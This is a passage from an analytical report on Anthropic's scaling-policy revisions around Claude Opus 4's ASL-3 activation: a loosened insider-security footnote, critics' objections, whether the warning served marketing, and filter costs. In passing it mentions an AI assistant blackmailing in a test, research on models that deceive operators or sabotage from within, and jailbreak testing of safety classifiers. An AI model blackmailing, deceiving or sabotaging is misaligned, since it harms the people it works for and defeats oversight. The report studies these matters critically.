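In the changelog at the back of the policy, Anthropic openly stated that it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment, because dangerous abilities don't naturally come in neat levels and defining each level ahead of time would add needless complexity. But on its public web page about revisions, Anthropic described the March version as "minor updates". It listed the new commitment to reconsider the thresholds but left out the old one it replaced. Someone who read only the web page would have thought the policy had become stricter.

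Obsolete later corrected its article to add that a document linked from that page did discuss the change. It is therefore fair to say that Anthropic withdrew the promise "quietly," but not secretly.

More broadly, Lovely questioned the value of a commitment that the company can take back. The spokesperson denied that Anthropic could change the policy whenever it liked. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have to propose a change, and the board has to approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to hold itself accountable. Lovely replied that the trust was behind schedule. According to TIME, it was supposed to have appointed three of five directors by November 2024, but Anthropic's website listed only four directors in total. The approval process probably prevents careless changes, but it doesn't give anyone outside Anthropic's structure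 a veto.

In Anthropic's defence, it said in the first RSP that it would update the document periodically and make "course corrections" to existing levels. But it expected most updates to be small, and the only substantial loosening it described was for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent.

People discussing Lovely's article online disagreed about whether the RSP had been a binding promise or the company's best plan at the time. Anthropic had used the word "commit", which supports Lovely's case. He objected to the precedent but called the change itself small compared with what other leading AI companies had done recently.

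The October 2024 rewrite also loosened a rule that neither critic had complained about. Under the 2023 policy, a model that passed the autonomy tests would have needed ASL-3 even if it had no knowledge of weapons. Anthropic no longer believed that such abilities required ASL-3, so it turned the tests into a "checkpoint" that led only to further testing and faster preparation.

Anthropic also changed the standard for releasing a model. In 2023, experts had to attack the model's safeguards and fail to get seriously dangerous help with, at a minimum, the most extreme CBRN risks and cybersecurity. From October 2024, the safeguards had to resist misuse only of the ability that had made them necessary. The filters on Opus 4 covered only biological weapons at first, so the 2023 standard would have been much harder to meet. But Anthropic made these changes seven months before the release and explained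 most of them at length, so they look less like a last-minute attempt to avoid the rules than the edit of 14 May 2025 does.

### The edit of 14 May

ASL-3 includes security against people who might steal the model weights. The policy lists "internal employees" among the potential thieves it covers, with a footnote limiting what this means.

Until 14 May, Anthropic promised in the footnote to "mitigate most insider risk". It excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", which seems to mean skilled employees working for a foreign government.

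In the new footnote, Anthropic commits to mitigating only "basic insider risk", which it defines as the risk from people who have no access, permanent or temporary, to "systems that process model weights". Anyone who has such access, or can request it for a limited time, is now a "sophisticated" insider and outside the requirement. The word "sophisticated" is misleading because the definition depends on access, not skill, so even a junior engineer with the right permissions qualifies.

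Anthropic still had controls that would hinder an employee with access, including a requirement that a colleague approve before anyone could reach the weights. But under the new wording, it could meet the ASL-3 standard even if those controls would fail to stop such an employee.

Anthropic justified the change by pointing to the kinds of harm it was trying to prevent. For weapons, it was mainly worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and it thought a universal jailbreak was more likely to lead to that than theft. In its view, the few employees who might be able to steal the weights did not change the risk much. At the AI R&D-4 threshold, it was worried about an AI system sabotaging the company from within, which could happen without theft.

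### Greenblatt's objections

Greenblatt, whose estimates of the danger from bioweapons were among the highest, published his criticism the day after the release. He welcomed the new protections but objected to "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute".

He first noted that Anthropic had called the revision minor without explaining what "systems that process model weights" were or how many employees could get access to them. If those employees included everyone who could work with the weights other than through a tightly restricted interface, they might be a large share of the technical staff.

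That would also weaken the protection against outsiders. Criminal hackers often break into a company by taking over an employee's account and using its access. A company that can't stop its own engineers from taking the weights may not be able to stop a gang that has stolen an engineer's login. Anthropic still promised to be highly protected against organised cybercrime, and Greenblatt doubted it could be if the exemption was broad. This is his best technical point, and Anthropic didn't address it when explaining the edit.

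He added that the change made it harder for staff to hold the company to account. An employee who understands security can judge the company's protections by asking, "How easily could I steal this?" If the standard no longer covers theft by that employee, finding that it would be easy isn't evidence that Anthropic is falling short.

Greenblatt also rejected both of Anthropic's justifications. He argued that a model stolen for commercial reasons could still spread to people interested in weapons. Theft would matter at the AI R&D-4 threshold too, he argued, because a model that could do a junior researcher's job would be very useful to a reckless or hostile developer. ASL-3 security has to be good enough for every model below the next threshold, and he thought that could include models that made AI research about five times as fast.

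An earlier change strengthens this last objection. In October 2024, Anthropic expected that a model able to replace an entry-level researcher would need stronger security than ASL-3, enough to stop a state from stealing it. In March 2025 the company split that threshold in two, kept the expectation only for the higher part, and assigned models that could do a junior researcher's job to ASL-3. Six weeks later it reduced what ASL-3 security covered, which lowered the protection for those models again.

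None of this was urgent for Opus 4, which Anthropic had found to be below the AI R&D-4 threshold. Greenblatt accepted that the new standard was defensible for the novice weapons threshold, which was the reason for activating ASL-3. He did not think it was a big deal if Opus 4 had slightly weaker security for a while, and noted that other companies' security commitments were worse. He was more worried about what the episode implied for later, more dangerous models.

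### Had Anthropic already broken the old rule?

Greenblatt's most serious suspicion was about the days or weeks before 14 May. His reasoning has four steps.

1. The policy requires ASL-3 security as soon as Anthropic decides that it can't rule out the danger.
2. Anthropic probably reached that decision about Opus 4 before 14 May, since the model came out on 22 May.
3. If its security had already met the old standard, it would have had little reason to lower the standard.
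4. So its security probably fell short, and the company may have been out of compliance until it changed the rule.

He did not claim to know that this had happened, and he listed innocent explanations. Anthropic might have met the old standard for a time with measures too expensive to keep up, or deleted every copy of the weights outside secure storage until the new version took effect. A late security review might have found a weakness, which the company covered with temporary measures. Or Anthropic might have decided about Opus 4 only after 14 May, though he hoped not, because delaying the tests until an easier rule was in force would have been especially bad.

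If ASL-3 safeguards aren't ready, the policy lets the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a quicker, temporary substitute that gives the same level of protection, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. They have to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but not the public. Anthropic could therefore have followed its rules throughout without leaving evidence that outsiders could find.

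It is harder to judge whether Anthropic decided late. Kaplan told TIME earlier in May that the company couldn't rule out the danger, but that interview could have been before or after the 14th. Anthropic had also chosen ASL-3 for its next model well before it knew the test results, so it had time to find problems with the security standard before it had to comply.

Step 3 is the weakest part of the argument. A company that already meets the strictest interpretation of a rule may still rewrite it because it is unclear. This is more plausible because Karnofsky recalled in 2026 that staff had disagreed about whether ASL-3 covered employees with authorised access. Anthropic's leaders had to approve a written case that the company met the standard before the launch, which would have been hard while staff disagreed about what the standard was, so the edit may simply have settled that disagreement.

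But it settled the argument in favour of the interpretation that was easier to meet. People who held the stricter one might well have said that Anthropic was failing the old standard. Karnofsky's account therefore makes it more likely that the change was an honest clarification, but it doesn't rule out a breach.

Anthropic's record on reporting its own mistakes is slightly reassuring. In October 2024, it listed four ways it had fallen short of the first RSP, including finishing a round of tests three days late, and judged that all four posed minimal risk. This shows that the company will admit to small lapses, but a gap in the security of its best model would have been much more embarrassing to disclose just before a launch.

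Anthropic narrowed the rule eight days before relying on it. It is a reasonable guess that its security had failed the old rule, and the claim that it broke its policy depends on that guess and several others. Greenblatt concluded that outsiders can see little, and he wanted external audits and public risk assessments before anyone trusted policies like this to keep people safe.

Mowshowitz could complain about the timing and still conclude that Anthropic had passed its test, because the company did not look for an excuse to avoid ASL-3 altogether. But if Anthropic believed its old footnote covered too many people, it could have corrected the footnote in the October 2024 or March 2025 revision, when nobody could have linked the change to a particular launch.

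### Who counts as an insider?

The footnote caused a second dispute later, under the same version of the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, argued that Anthropic was not meeting its security standard on a common-sense reading. Anthropic runs Claude in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and it promises in the policy to protect against "corporate espionage teams". Habryka wrote that if senior executives at one of those companies approved a theft, their team would have almost unlimited physical access to machines holding the weights.

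Jason Clinton, who works on security at Anthropic, answered that the company applied ASL-3 to cloud providers as it did everywhere else, with no exceptions. He later told Habryka that the 14 May edit dealt with the concern. Karnofsky agreed that the policy did not cover the threat. He did not think cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from their partners. At this level of AI ability, he was mainly worried about individual terrorists and small groups, and he thought security that kept out most opportunistic thieves was enough to contain that threat.

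The edit has this effect only if people at Amazon, Google or Microsoft count as Anthropic's "insiders". Habryka thought this reading was too broad. He had asked between five and fifteen people, many with some knowledge of computer security, and all of them took "insiders" to mean people who worked for Anthropic. He had thought the exemption covered 50 to 100 people, but he estimated that the broader reading would cover 2,000 to 3,000.

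Karnofsky replied that the US government's cybersecurity agency defines insiders in a way closer to his own reading, and that he didn't believe thousands of people at the cloud companies had authorised access to the weights. But the footnote refers to access to *systems that process* the weights, which is much broader than access to the weights themselves. Karnofsky acknowledged that he had been thinking of the narrower group. After asking around, he still wasn't sure why Anthropic had worded the footnote that way, and he said he would push for a clearer version.

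The practical danger was probably small. Habryka estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider such a theft worth attempting within a year. One sceptic told him the chance was close to zero, because the theft would be a serious crime and exposure would do the company enormous damage. Habryka also thought it sensible for Anthropic not to defend against such a theft, as long as it said so clearly. He had long considered its security promises unrealistically ambitious.

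The dispute shows more about the policy than about the danger. Anthropic had presented the edit as a minor revision to a footnote about insiders, and it later relied on that footnote to answer an accusation about three of the world's largest companies. If a senior Anthropic employee who worked on the RSP couldn't explain the footnote's wording, outsiders could hardly tell whether the company was complying. The confusion also makes it less likely that someone wrote the footnote as a deliberate loophole for cloud providers, since anyone who had planned that would presumably have known what the wording was for.

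### What the changes suggest about motive

If Anthropic had acted only out of caution, we would expect it to have kept its rules as the danger approached, or to have loosened them only for safety reasons that it explained. The edit of 14 May partly fits that expectation, because Anthropic gave an argument about which threats mattered, and even Greenblatt found the edit defensible for weapons made by novices. Withdrawing the promise about ASL-4 fits less well, because the reason Anthropic gave, that the old approach was complicated, has more to do with convenience than safety.

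| Fact or claim | How well supported | Reading it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withdrew its promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Established by its own changelog | Easy call, weakly |
| It published higher thresholds and tested Opus 4 against them | The thresholds are public, and an employee pointed to the tests in the system card | Caution |
| Its public summaries left out or played down what the policy had lost | Established | Marketing |
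| It stopped requiring protection against employees with access to the weights' systems, eight days before release | Established | Easy call |
| Its security had failed the old standard | Inferred from the timing | Easy call, if true |
| It broke the policy before 14 May | A further inference, with several innocent explanations | None of the three directly, but it would weaken the caution reading |

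The edit supports the easy-call reading more than the others. On that reading, a company will loosen any requirement it can't meet cheaply or in time, and protecting weights from people who already have access to them is among the most expensive kinds of security. In one demanding version that Greenblatt described, a randomly chosen colleague would have to inspect all the code whenever someone wanted to do anything unusual with the weights. Anthropic did not publish what meeting the old standard would have cost, so outsiders can't tell how much the edit saved.

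The evidence for the marketing reading is mostly about presentation. Anthropic explained the activation to a national magazine, but announced the edit in a short entry on its policy updates page and in the policy's changelog. Most companies publicise good news more than bad, so this is weak evidence of a deliberate plan, but the public heard much more about the new protections than about the requirements Anthropic had removed. A commenter on Greenblatt's post argued that such policies are toothless and exist to make a company look responsible and its models look powerful. Someone else replied that Anthropic's employees don't see the RSP as public relations, but predicted that its leaders would do whatever they thought best, if necessary by editing the policy in ways they could defend.

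The edit also shows that the written rule had some force. Few people outside Anthropic could check whether it was following the RSP, so its leaders could have left the old footnote in place and ignored it. Instead they took a formal change to the board and published it, which opened them to this criticism. Staff evidently felt that they had to comply with the text, but the company was able to change it shortly before the requirement applied.

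## Did presenting the model as dangerous help to sell it or raise money?

Anthropic put Opus 4 on sale and presented it as a possible weapons risk on the same day. By September 2025, investors valued the company at three times its March valuation. Its leaders say openly that safety brings in business. The warning would count as marketing if it was good for business and this influenced whether Anthropic gave it or how prominently, even if no one at the company lied.

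### How a warning could bring in money

Presenting a model as dangerous could help to sell it by suggesting that it is powerful. If a model knows enough biology to worry a chief scientist, customers may assume that it is good at other difficult things too. Leike's launch-day post encouraged that assumption by calling the model "so strong" that it needed extra safeguards. Maginative's *Anthropic's Claude 4 Is Here*, an article in the trade press, moved from coding scores and happy customers to "a darker side to this story" that made the launch "particularly fascinating".

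A warning about a model can also reassure customers. A bank can't easily check whether an AI company is careful, so it looks for visible signs, such as the company restricting its own best product. Investors worried about lawsuits and regulators deciding which companies to trust might value the same signs.

These two effects are in tension, since one works best when the model sounds dangerous and the other when it sounds safe. They are compatible if customers conclude that the model is powerful and the company handling it is careful, which is close to what Anthropic said about Opus 4.

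The announcement more plausibly reassured business customers than impressed them with the model's power, because they can test a model's abilities for themselves. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, a Fortune profile, reports that the drug company Novo Nordisk evaluated many models before building a system around Claude. The system cut the time to compile clinical trial reports from at least 12 weeks to about 10 minutes. A company that has run such tests learns little more from hearing that the model is good at virology. The suggestion that a model is powerful would have more effect on people who don't test models, including investors guessing which company will lead in five years.

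Alarming the public was also less risky for Anthropic than for OpenAI, because Anthropic sold mostly to businesses. Reuters' *Exclusive-Anthropic hits $3 billion in annualized revenue on business demand for AI* (2025) put Claude's web traffic in April 2025 at about 2% of ChatGPT's, while OpenAI earned most of its revenue from ChatGPT subscriptions. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, argues that Anthropic's talk of catastrophe impressed engineers, business buyers and investors but may be driving ordinary users away. Airlines had learned by the 1930s to keep pictures of mountains, night flights and even maintenance work out of their advertising, because each might make people think of a crash.

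On this argument, a bioweapons warning would have been a worse commercial move for OpenAI than for Anthropic. Yet OpenAI gave a very similar warning about ChatGPT Agent eight weeks after Anthropic's. Either such warnings do little to put off consumers, or OpenAI was willing to accept the harm.

### Who made the charge, and what were they talking about?

Several well-known critics have accused Anthropic of using danger as publicity, but most of them were not discussing the decision to activate ASL-3.

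The closest thing to a direct accusation came from the commenter on Greenblatt's post who called such policies toothless and thought they existed only to show responsibility and "hype up how powerful a given model ended up". Greenblatt answered that Anthropic's employees don't see the RSP that way, and his best guess was that Amodei doesn't either. The commenter replied that a policy can work as public relations without anyone intending it to. That is a fair point, but it makes the charge harder to test, because what the staff believe is no longer evidence for or against it.

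Both also mentioned evidence on the other side. The commenter thought Anthropic's public page of policy changes counted slightly against the cynical view, since a company deliberately gaming its policy would have little reason to keep one. Greenblatt suggested that Anthropic might want the RSP partly to protect itself from investors, who would find it harder to push for cuts in safety spending if the company had already made a public promise.

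Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute, discussed Opus 4 on their podcast four days after its release (Bender and Hanna 2025, *Like Magic Intelligence in the Cloud*). They went through an Anthropic researcher's posts about the model's behaviour, including its tendency in tests to report wrongdoing, and about the company's assessment of the model's welfare. Bender concluded that "it's all advertising". Neither mentioned ASL-3 or Anthropic's weapons tests.

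Their main objection was that Anthropic described a text generator as if it had goals and values. This objection doesn't apply well to the bioweapons warning, because a model needs no goals to help a novice plan an attack, as long as the text it produces is useful.

Bender made a broader argument in KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, a radio interview later that year. She called doomerism "another kind of AI hype", because saying that a system could kill everyone implies that it is very powerful. She was talking about predictions of human extinction, but the same logic applies to a claim that a model might help to cause a pandemic. Hanna added that hype works through the fear of missing out, and that managers buy AI because they expect competitors to leave them behind. A frightening model could well strengthen that fear. But the argument applies equally to true and false warnings, so it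 can't show whether Anthropic had grounds for this one.

Khlaaf accuses Anthropic of offering false reassurance. When the company later changed its policy, she said it had marketed itself with a "veneer of safety" and called the change "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business", according to the AI Now Institute. Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, has also described Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon as a magic trick and security theatre. In the institute's summary, she argues that a filter to stop Claude revealing nuclear secrets is pointless if Claude never had access to them.

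Opus 4's first filters covered biology, where her point is weaker. Governments keep the most important nuclear designs secret, but much of the relevant biology is in published papers, and Anthropic had measured a large difference between the attack plans people wrote with and without the model.

### Seeking sales and seeking rules

David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, made a different accusation on 14 October 2025, almost five months after the activation. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He meant that the company was frightening people into supporting rules that it could meet more easily than its smaller competitors. Sacks, who is also a venture investor, blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting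 start-ups. He was answering a post by Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy.

Clark called the accusation of regulatory capture "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Amodei rejected the accusation and that LinkedIn co-founder Hoffman defended Anthropic. Small reported that by April 2026 critics including Sacks were saying the same about Claude Mythos.

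The claim that presenting the model as dangerous helped sales needs separate evidence from the claim that it helped Anthropic win favourable rules. To win such rules, a company has to alarm voters and legislators, which may put off the buyers it needs to impress. The activation could have helped Anthropic with regulation, because a law requiring filters would hurt a company that had already built them less than its rivals.

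There is only modest evidence for this theory. Anthropic did endorse California's AI law, which Kahn describes as requiring companies that build powerful models to disclose how they try to prevent catastrophes. But most start-ups don't build such models, and disclosure is a much lighter burden than real-time filters. Anthropic's position also made it enemies in Washington, where the administration wanted a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules. Amodei was absent from a White House dinner for technology leaders that September, although he says Anthropic has "lots of friends" in the administration.

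There is better evidence that some of Anthropic's alarming publicity was meant for policymakers. The developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) quotes a member of its alignment-science team as saying that the blackmail exercise was meant to give the company "something to describe to policymakers", with results "visceral enough to land with people". The remark concerns the blackmail exercise, not the weapons trials, and someone who sincerely feared misbehaving AI would also want legislators to pay attention. But it makes it less likely that Anthropic ignored how its warnings would sound.

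### What Anthropic told its customers

If Anthropic thought the weapons warning would sell Opus 4, we would expect to find it in the sales material, but the company hardly mentioned it in the main launch post. Anthropic opened the post by calling Opus 4 "the world's best coding model", then presented benchmark scores, new tools for developers and praise from ten companies, five for each of the two models it was launching. All ten companies talked about performance, mostly in coding, and none mentioned safety.

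The post mentions ASL-3 once, near the end, in a sentence about testing and safety measures "for higher AI Safety Levels like ASL-3". It doesn't explain what the level is for or mention biology. The sentence also refers to both models, although only Opus 4 had the stricter safeguards. A developer who read only the post would not have known that Anthropic was worried about weapons.

Anthropic put the warning in a separate announcement and in the system card, and Kaplan explained it to TIME. The company may have kept the warning apart from its advertising because it wanted policymakers and the public to hear it but didn't expect it to win over programmers. The separation may also have been a subtler kind of marketing, in which the press reports that the model is powerful while the company's own advertising stays positive.

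Anthropic's *Your partner in safer, more responsible AI*, a sales document from the period of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, presented a low safety level as a selling point. It told business customers that the model "remains at AI Safety Level 2" and so needed no higher standard of protection. Anthropic could no longer say this about its best model once it had put Opus 4 under ASL-3.

The same document lists the RSP among the company's achievements and promises "fewer PR crises, less downtime, and lower chances of regulatory fines", under a heading that includes the words "Competitive Advantages". In it, an executive at the banking software company nCino says that trust and security policy was among the first things his firm asked AI providers about, and that Anthropic seemed ahead of the competition.

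The sales sheet does mention danger, but as a problem with AI in general. In it, Anthropic describes its research on models that hide malicious behaviour or deceive their operators, warns that such behaviour could cause data breaches or sabotage inside a company, and offers its expertise as the answer. This is a familiar way of selling, and it shows that Anthropic was willing to use fear of AI commercially before May 2025. It has since done so in a television advertisement, which Gioino describes as opening on a burning house and moving on to rows of tombstones while a voice asked, "Can AI be trusted?" Sam Altman said he had taken it for satire. Unlike the May 2025 warning, neither the sales sheet nor the advertisement told customers that Claude itself might be dangerous.

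### Does safety sell?

Anthropic's leaders say its safety work helps sales. Amodei told Kahn that the company had found "synergies" between that work and building models that businesses want, because "businesses value trust and reliability". In a section of Kahn's profile headed "Safety leads to sales", a Salesforce executive says that customers, especially in finance and health care, pushed his company towards a closer relationship with Anthropic because they felt Claude was more secure than its competitors.

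"Safety" covers several things here, though. Kate Jensen, who had run Anthropic's sales, said customers trusted Claude to "just work", and summed up their question as "Does the model do what you asked it to do?" A bank cares about made-up figures and leaked secrets, which bioweapons filters don't prevent. The filters could help sales only indirectly, by making the company look responsible or by showing that it can build ones that work.

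Kahn also concluded that Claude was winning business customers largely because it did better than its rivals at tasks those customers cared about, above all coding. The design company Figma used OpenAI's models for many of its early AI features, but chose Claude for a product that turns typed instructions into working apps because Claude's code was "consistently impressive". Reuters also named code generation as a major reason for Anthropic's growth.

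### Sales before and after the announcement

Most of the available figures are for run-rate revenue, which is revenue from a short period, typically the latest month, projected over a year. A company that earned $250 million last month has a run rate of $3 billion, even if it has never earned that much in a year.

Perrigo reported in May 2025 that Claude was bringing in revenue at a run rate of over $2 billion a year. Reuters, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the run rate was nearly $1 billion in December 2024, passed $2 billion around the end of March and reached $3 billion at the end of May. Anthropic later said that the run rate had passed $5 billion by August. Willison (2026) collected the company's later statements, which put it at about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and over $30 billion in early April 2026.

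These figures give a rough idea of whether growth sped up after the warning.

| Period | Change in run rate | Average growth per month |
|---|---|---|
| The year to December 2024 | Tenfold, to about $1 billion | 21% |
| January to March 2025 | $1 billion to $2 billion | 26% |
| April and May 2025 | $2 billion to $3 billion | 22% |
| June to August 2025 | $3 billion to over $5 billion | 19% to 29% |
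| August to December 2025 | $5 billion to $9 billion | 12% to 16% |
| January to early April 2026 | $9 billion to over $30 billion | Over 40% |

The tenfold rise in 2024 comes from VentureBeat. The figures for the second half of 2025 are ranges because the exact date in August when the run rate passed $5 billion is unknown. The underlying numbers are rounded, so small differences between the rows are not meaningful.

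Anthropic's revenue growth did not obviously speed up in the summer of 2025. If the run rate had kept growing at 22% a month after May, it would have reached about $5.4 billion by the end of August, close to the actual figure. The activation came only nine days before the end of May, so it can't explain much of the rise from $2 billion to $3 billion. The fastest growth came in early 2026, long after the announcement. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) gives a figure for the end of July 2026 that is more than twenty times the one for May 2025.

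Steady growth doesn't prove that the warning had no effect, because growth might have slowed without it. A sharp rise would have proved little, since on the same day Anthropic launched two models, made its programming tool Claude Code generally available and gave developers four other new features. By September Claude Code alone was generating revenue at a rate of over $500 million a year, and its usage had grown more than tenfold in three months.

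Better sales figures still wouldn't show whether warnings help to sell a model. An improvement in a model's general ability can raise its coding scores, which attract customers, and also its virology scores, which prompt a weapons warning. Warnings and sales would then rise together even if no customer ever heard a warning.

Separate figures for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 would be more informative, since only Opus 4 came with a warning. Even then, Opus 4 cost five times as much, so price could explain a difference in sales. The most direct evidence would come from asking buyers what they knew about ASL-3 and whether it mattered to them.

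### What investors paid for

Anthropic raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $61.5 billion in March 2025, two months before the activation, and $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion in September, four months after it. Compared with revenue, this threefold rise in valuation doesn't seem to support the marketing reading.

Anthropic's run rate was about $1.3 billion at the time of the March round, if we add the 30% growth that VentureBeat reported for the first two months of the year to the December figure. Investors therefore valued the company at about 47 times its annualised revenue in March, and at no more than 37 times in September. At the March multiple, it would have been worth about $236 billion in September.

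Revenue growth is therefore more than enough to account for the higher valuation. Investors paid less for each dollar of sales than before, whereas they might have paid more if the warning had convinced them that Anthropic's technology was more powerful than they had thought. This is only suggestive, because the ratio of valuation to sales usually falls as a company grows, and the warning could have kept it from falling further.

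Investors did mention safety. Divesh Makan of ICONIQ, which led the September round, said the investment reflected his firm's faith in the values of Amodei's team and in its influence on how responsible AI develops. He also called Claude reliable and said it had "a trustworthy foundation". Anthropic listed its technical talent, research and focus on safety among the causes of its growth. But its chief financial officer said the round showed investors' confidence in "our financial performance", and the announcement doesn't mention ASL-3 or weapons.

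Makan's quote comes from Anthropic's press release, where people say what the company would like readers to hear, so it is better evidence of the image Anthropic wanted than of why ICONIQ invested. That image includes responsibility, which is evidence that reassurance had some commercial value. But Anthropic had been building this reputation since 2021, and one decision in May 2025 can have added only part of it.

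### Poor choices for an advertisement

Anthropic's written statements were full of qualifications, which would be strange if the activation was mainly for publicity. The company said, in effect, that it was still checking whether the model was dangerous, and that is a weak way to promote a product. Kaplan and Leike were less guarded in some of their remarks, and those remarks best fit the marketing interpretation.

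Anthropic also volunteered weaknesses in its security. According to Perrigo, it still considered itself vulnerable to theft by the most capable states. A company spokesperson said a researcher had already found one universal jailbreak, which Anthropic fixed after paying $25,000 for it. Kaplan said of the safeguards, "I don't want to claim that it's perfect in any way". Security-conscious customers might respect this candour, but admitting weaknesses is an unusual way to reassure them.

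Filters can also annoy paying users, especially biologists doing legitimate work. Kaplan worried that broader filters would put Claude at a disadvantage, which suggests that Anthropic saw the filters as a commercial risk, even if the announcement brought some benefit.

Anthropic's treatment of Sonnet 4 is harder to reconcile with a wish to advertise danger. In its launch post, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 4 scored 72.7% on SWE-bench, a test of real programming tasks, and Opus 4 scored 72.5%. Sonnet 4 cost $3 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for input and $15 for output, compared with $15 and $75 for Opus 4, and was also available to free users. Anthropic left the weapons warning off Sonnet 4, the model that most people would use, even though such a warning might have made it look powerful. It also in effect told biologists that a cheaper model, nearly identical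 in coding, came without the new filters.

Anthropic may have attached the warning only to Opus 4 because Sonnet 4 had given novices much less help in the trial of attack planning. A defender of the marketing reading can argue that a warning works best on the more expensive model because it makes that model seem special. This is possible, but the test results are a simpler explanation, and Anthropic could have promoted Opus 4 by relying on its statement that the model did better in most areas.

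### Profit and motive

A restaurant owner may keep a clean kitchen both to attract customers and to avoid making them ill. If the activation brought in business, that would fit both Anthropic's hope for a "race to the top" and a cynical view of its motives. The revenue record is therefore some evidence about the benefit of looking careful, but almost none about whether Anthropic also cared about the harm.

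Exaggeration would be better evidence of a commercial motive, because a company that gives a warning mainly to sell a product has a reason to overstate it. Anthropic's written claim was about as strong as its test results supported. Internal emails or planning documents could still reveal a commercial motive, for instance if they showed marketing staff asking for a higher safety level before the tests were finished, but nobody has published any such documents.

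Commercial pressure could also have influenced which dangers Anthropic chose to talk about, without any exaggeration. Khlaaf complains that the company has always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to present harms such as fraud, malware and ordinary chatbot errors. A warning about pandemics is unlikely to put off a bank, which was never going to ask about viruses, but a warning that the model makes mistakes with figures might. Staff could sincerely believe every warning they gave even if the company found some warnings easier to give than others. The blackmail test is a counterexample. It concerned an AI assistant with access to a company's emails, which is close to what Anthropic was selling, and Anthropic published the result despite the risk of the kind of backlash that Goldman described.

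## How much did the safeguards cost, and were they already built?

The easy-call reading seems to have no well-known advocate and is mainly an inference from Anthropic's own statements. After launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Anthropic decided to "preemptively implement enhanced protections" for its next top model. By the time it had to decide about Opus 4, it had already chosen the safeguards and built most of them. It expected the filters to affect only a narrow range of traffic, and it mentioned no delay to Opus 4. In February 2026, Anthropic said that ASL-3 had come at "reasonable costs to the operation of the company".

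Mowshowitz, one of the decision's strongest supporters, also came closest among commentators to saying that it required little of Anthropic. He asked how annoying ASL-3 would be in practice and answered, "Slightly annoying? But only very slightly?" He thought the extra computing and tighter security cost little, but still praised the company. Under the easy-call reading, such an easy decision reveals little about what Anthropic would do if safeguards cost more, but that conclusion depends on how much these safeguards actually cost.

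### What the filters cost to run

The first version of Anthropic's filters needed too much computing to be practical. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's summary of its research for general readers, describes this prototype, which 183 outside testers attacked for more than 3,000 hours. None of them found a universal jailbreak, but the prototype also refused too many harmless requests.

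The researchers then reduced both problems, partly by building the filters from a smaller Claude model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025), the research paper behind the summary, reports that the improved filters added 23.7% to the computing needed to run Claude. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the filters raised the share Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, a difference small enough that it could have been chance.

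Anthropic gave no new figures when it released Opus 4. It wrote that the filters added "only moderate compute overhead" and that it had significantly reduced false alarms since the research stage. Mowshowitz guessed that the extra computing was on the order of 1%.

His guess was probably too low. Sharma and colleagues had measured the 23.7% on a Sonnet model, and Anthropic charged five times as much for Opus 4 as for Sonnet. If Opus 4 also cost five times as much to run, the same filters would have added about 5% to that cost. In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, likewise wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that for some models the filters were "close to 5% of total inference costs", meaning the costs of running a model for its users.

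Amodei wrote that this cut into the company's profit margins, and he worried that competitors could save money by removing their own filters. He was arguing for government action at the time, which gave him a reason to stress the cost. But a saving of 5% could tempt a company whose rivals had already removed their filters.

Anthropic's second generation of filters was much cheaper to run. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system. The first stage screens every conversation and adds very little computation because it reuses calculations Claude is already making. It passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a more powerful filter. In a summary of this work, Anthropic estimated that the new system would add roughly 1% to the cost of running Opus 4. Mowshowitz's figure therefore fits the filters of 2026 better than those of May 2025.

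Another comparison suggests that the older filters added more than 5% to computing needs. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that the new system needed only 3.5% as much extra computing as the previous generation. If the new system adds 1% to Opus 4's computing needs, the old one would have added nearly 30%. Anthropic may have rounded a smaller number up to 1%, so 5% remains a reasonable guess for the launch, but the true figure could be several times higher.

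The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. The new system flagged 0.05% of requests when Anthropic tried it on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. Anthropic called this an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, the figure in the first paper. But Cunningham and colleagues give a rate of 0.073% for the previous generation on real traffic, which makes the drop about a third.

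Those older filters were probably similar to the ones on Opus 4 at launch. Testers attacked them on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model Anthropic also used to test the ASL-3 filters before the release. If the two sets were similar, the Opus 4 filters blocked roughly one request in 1,400, perhaps fewer, since they covered only biology at first.

| Filters | Extra computing | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| First paper, January 2025 | 23.7% | 0.38 percentage points more than without filters |
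| Opus 4 at launch, May 2025 | "Moderate" (Anthropic), about 1% (Mowshowitz's guess) | No figure published |
| Previous generation, as measured by Cunningham and colleagues | The baseline for their comparison | 0.073% of requests |
| Successor, January 2026 | About 1% on Opus 4 | 0.05% of requests |

Anthropic's description of the same costs changed over time. In February 2025 it called the 23.7% and 0.38% figures "only minimal additional cost". Cunningham and colleagues, all at Anthropic, later wrote that these costs had "limited the deployment viability" of the system. Neither description is neutral, because the company was promoting the first system in 2025 and its replacement in 2026.

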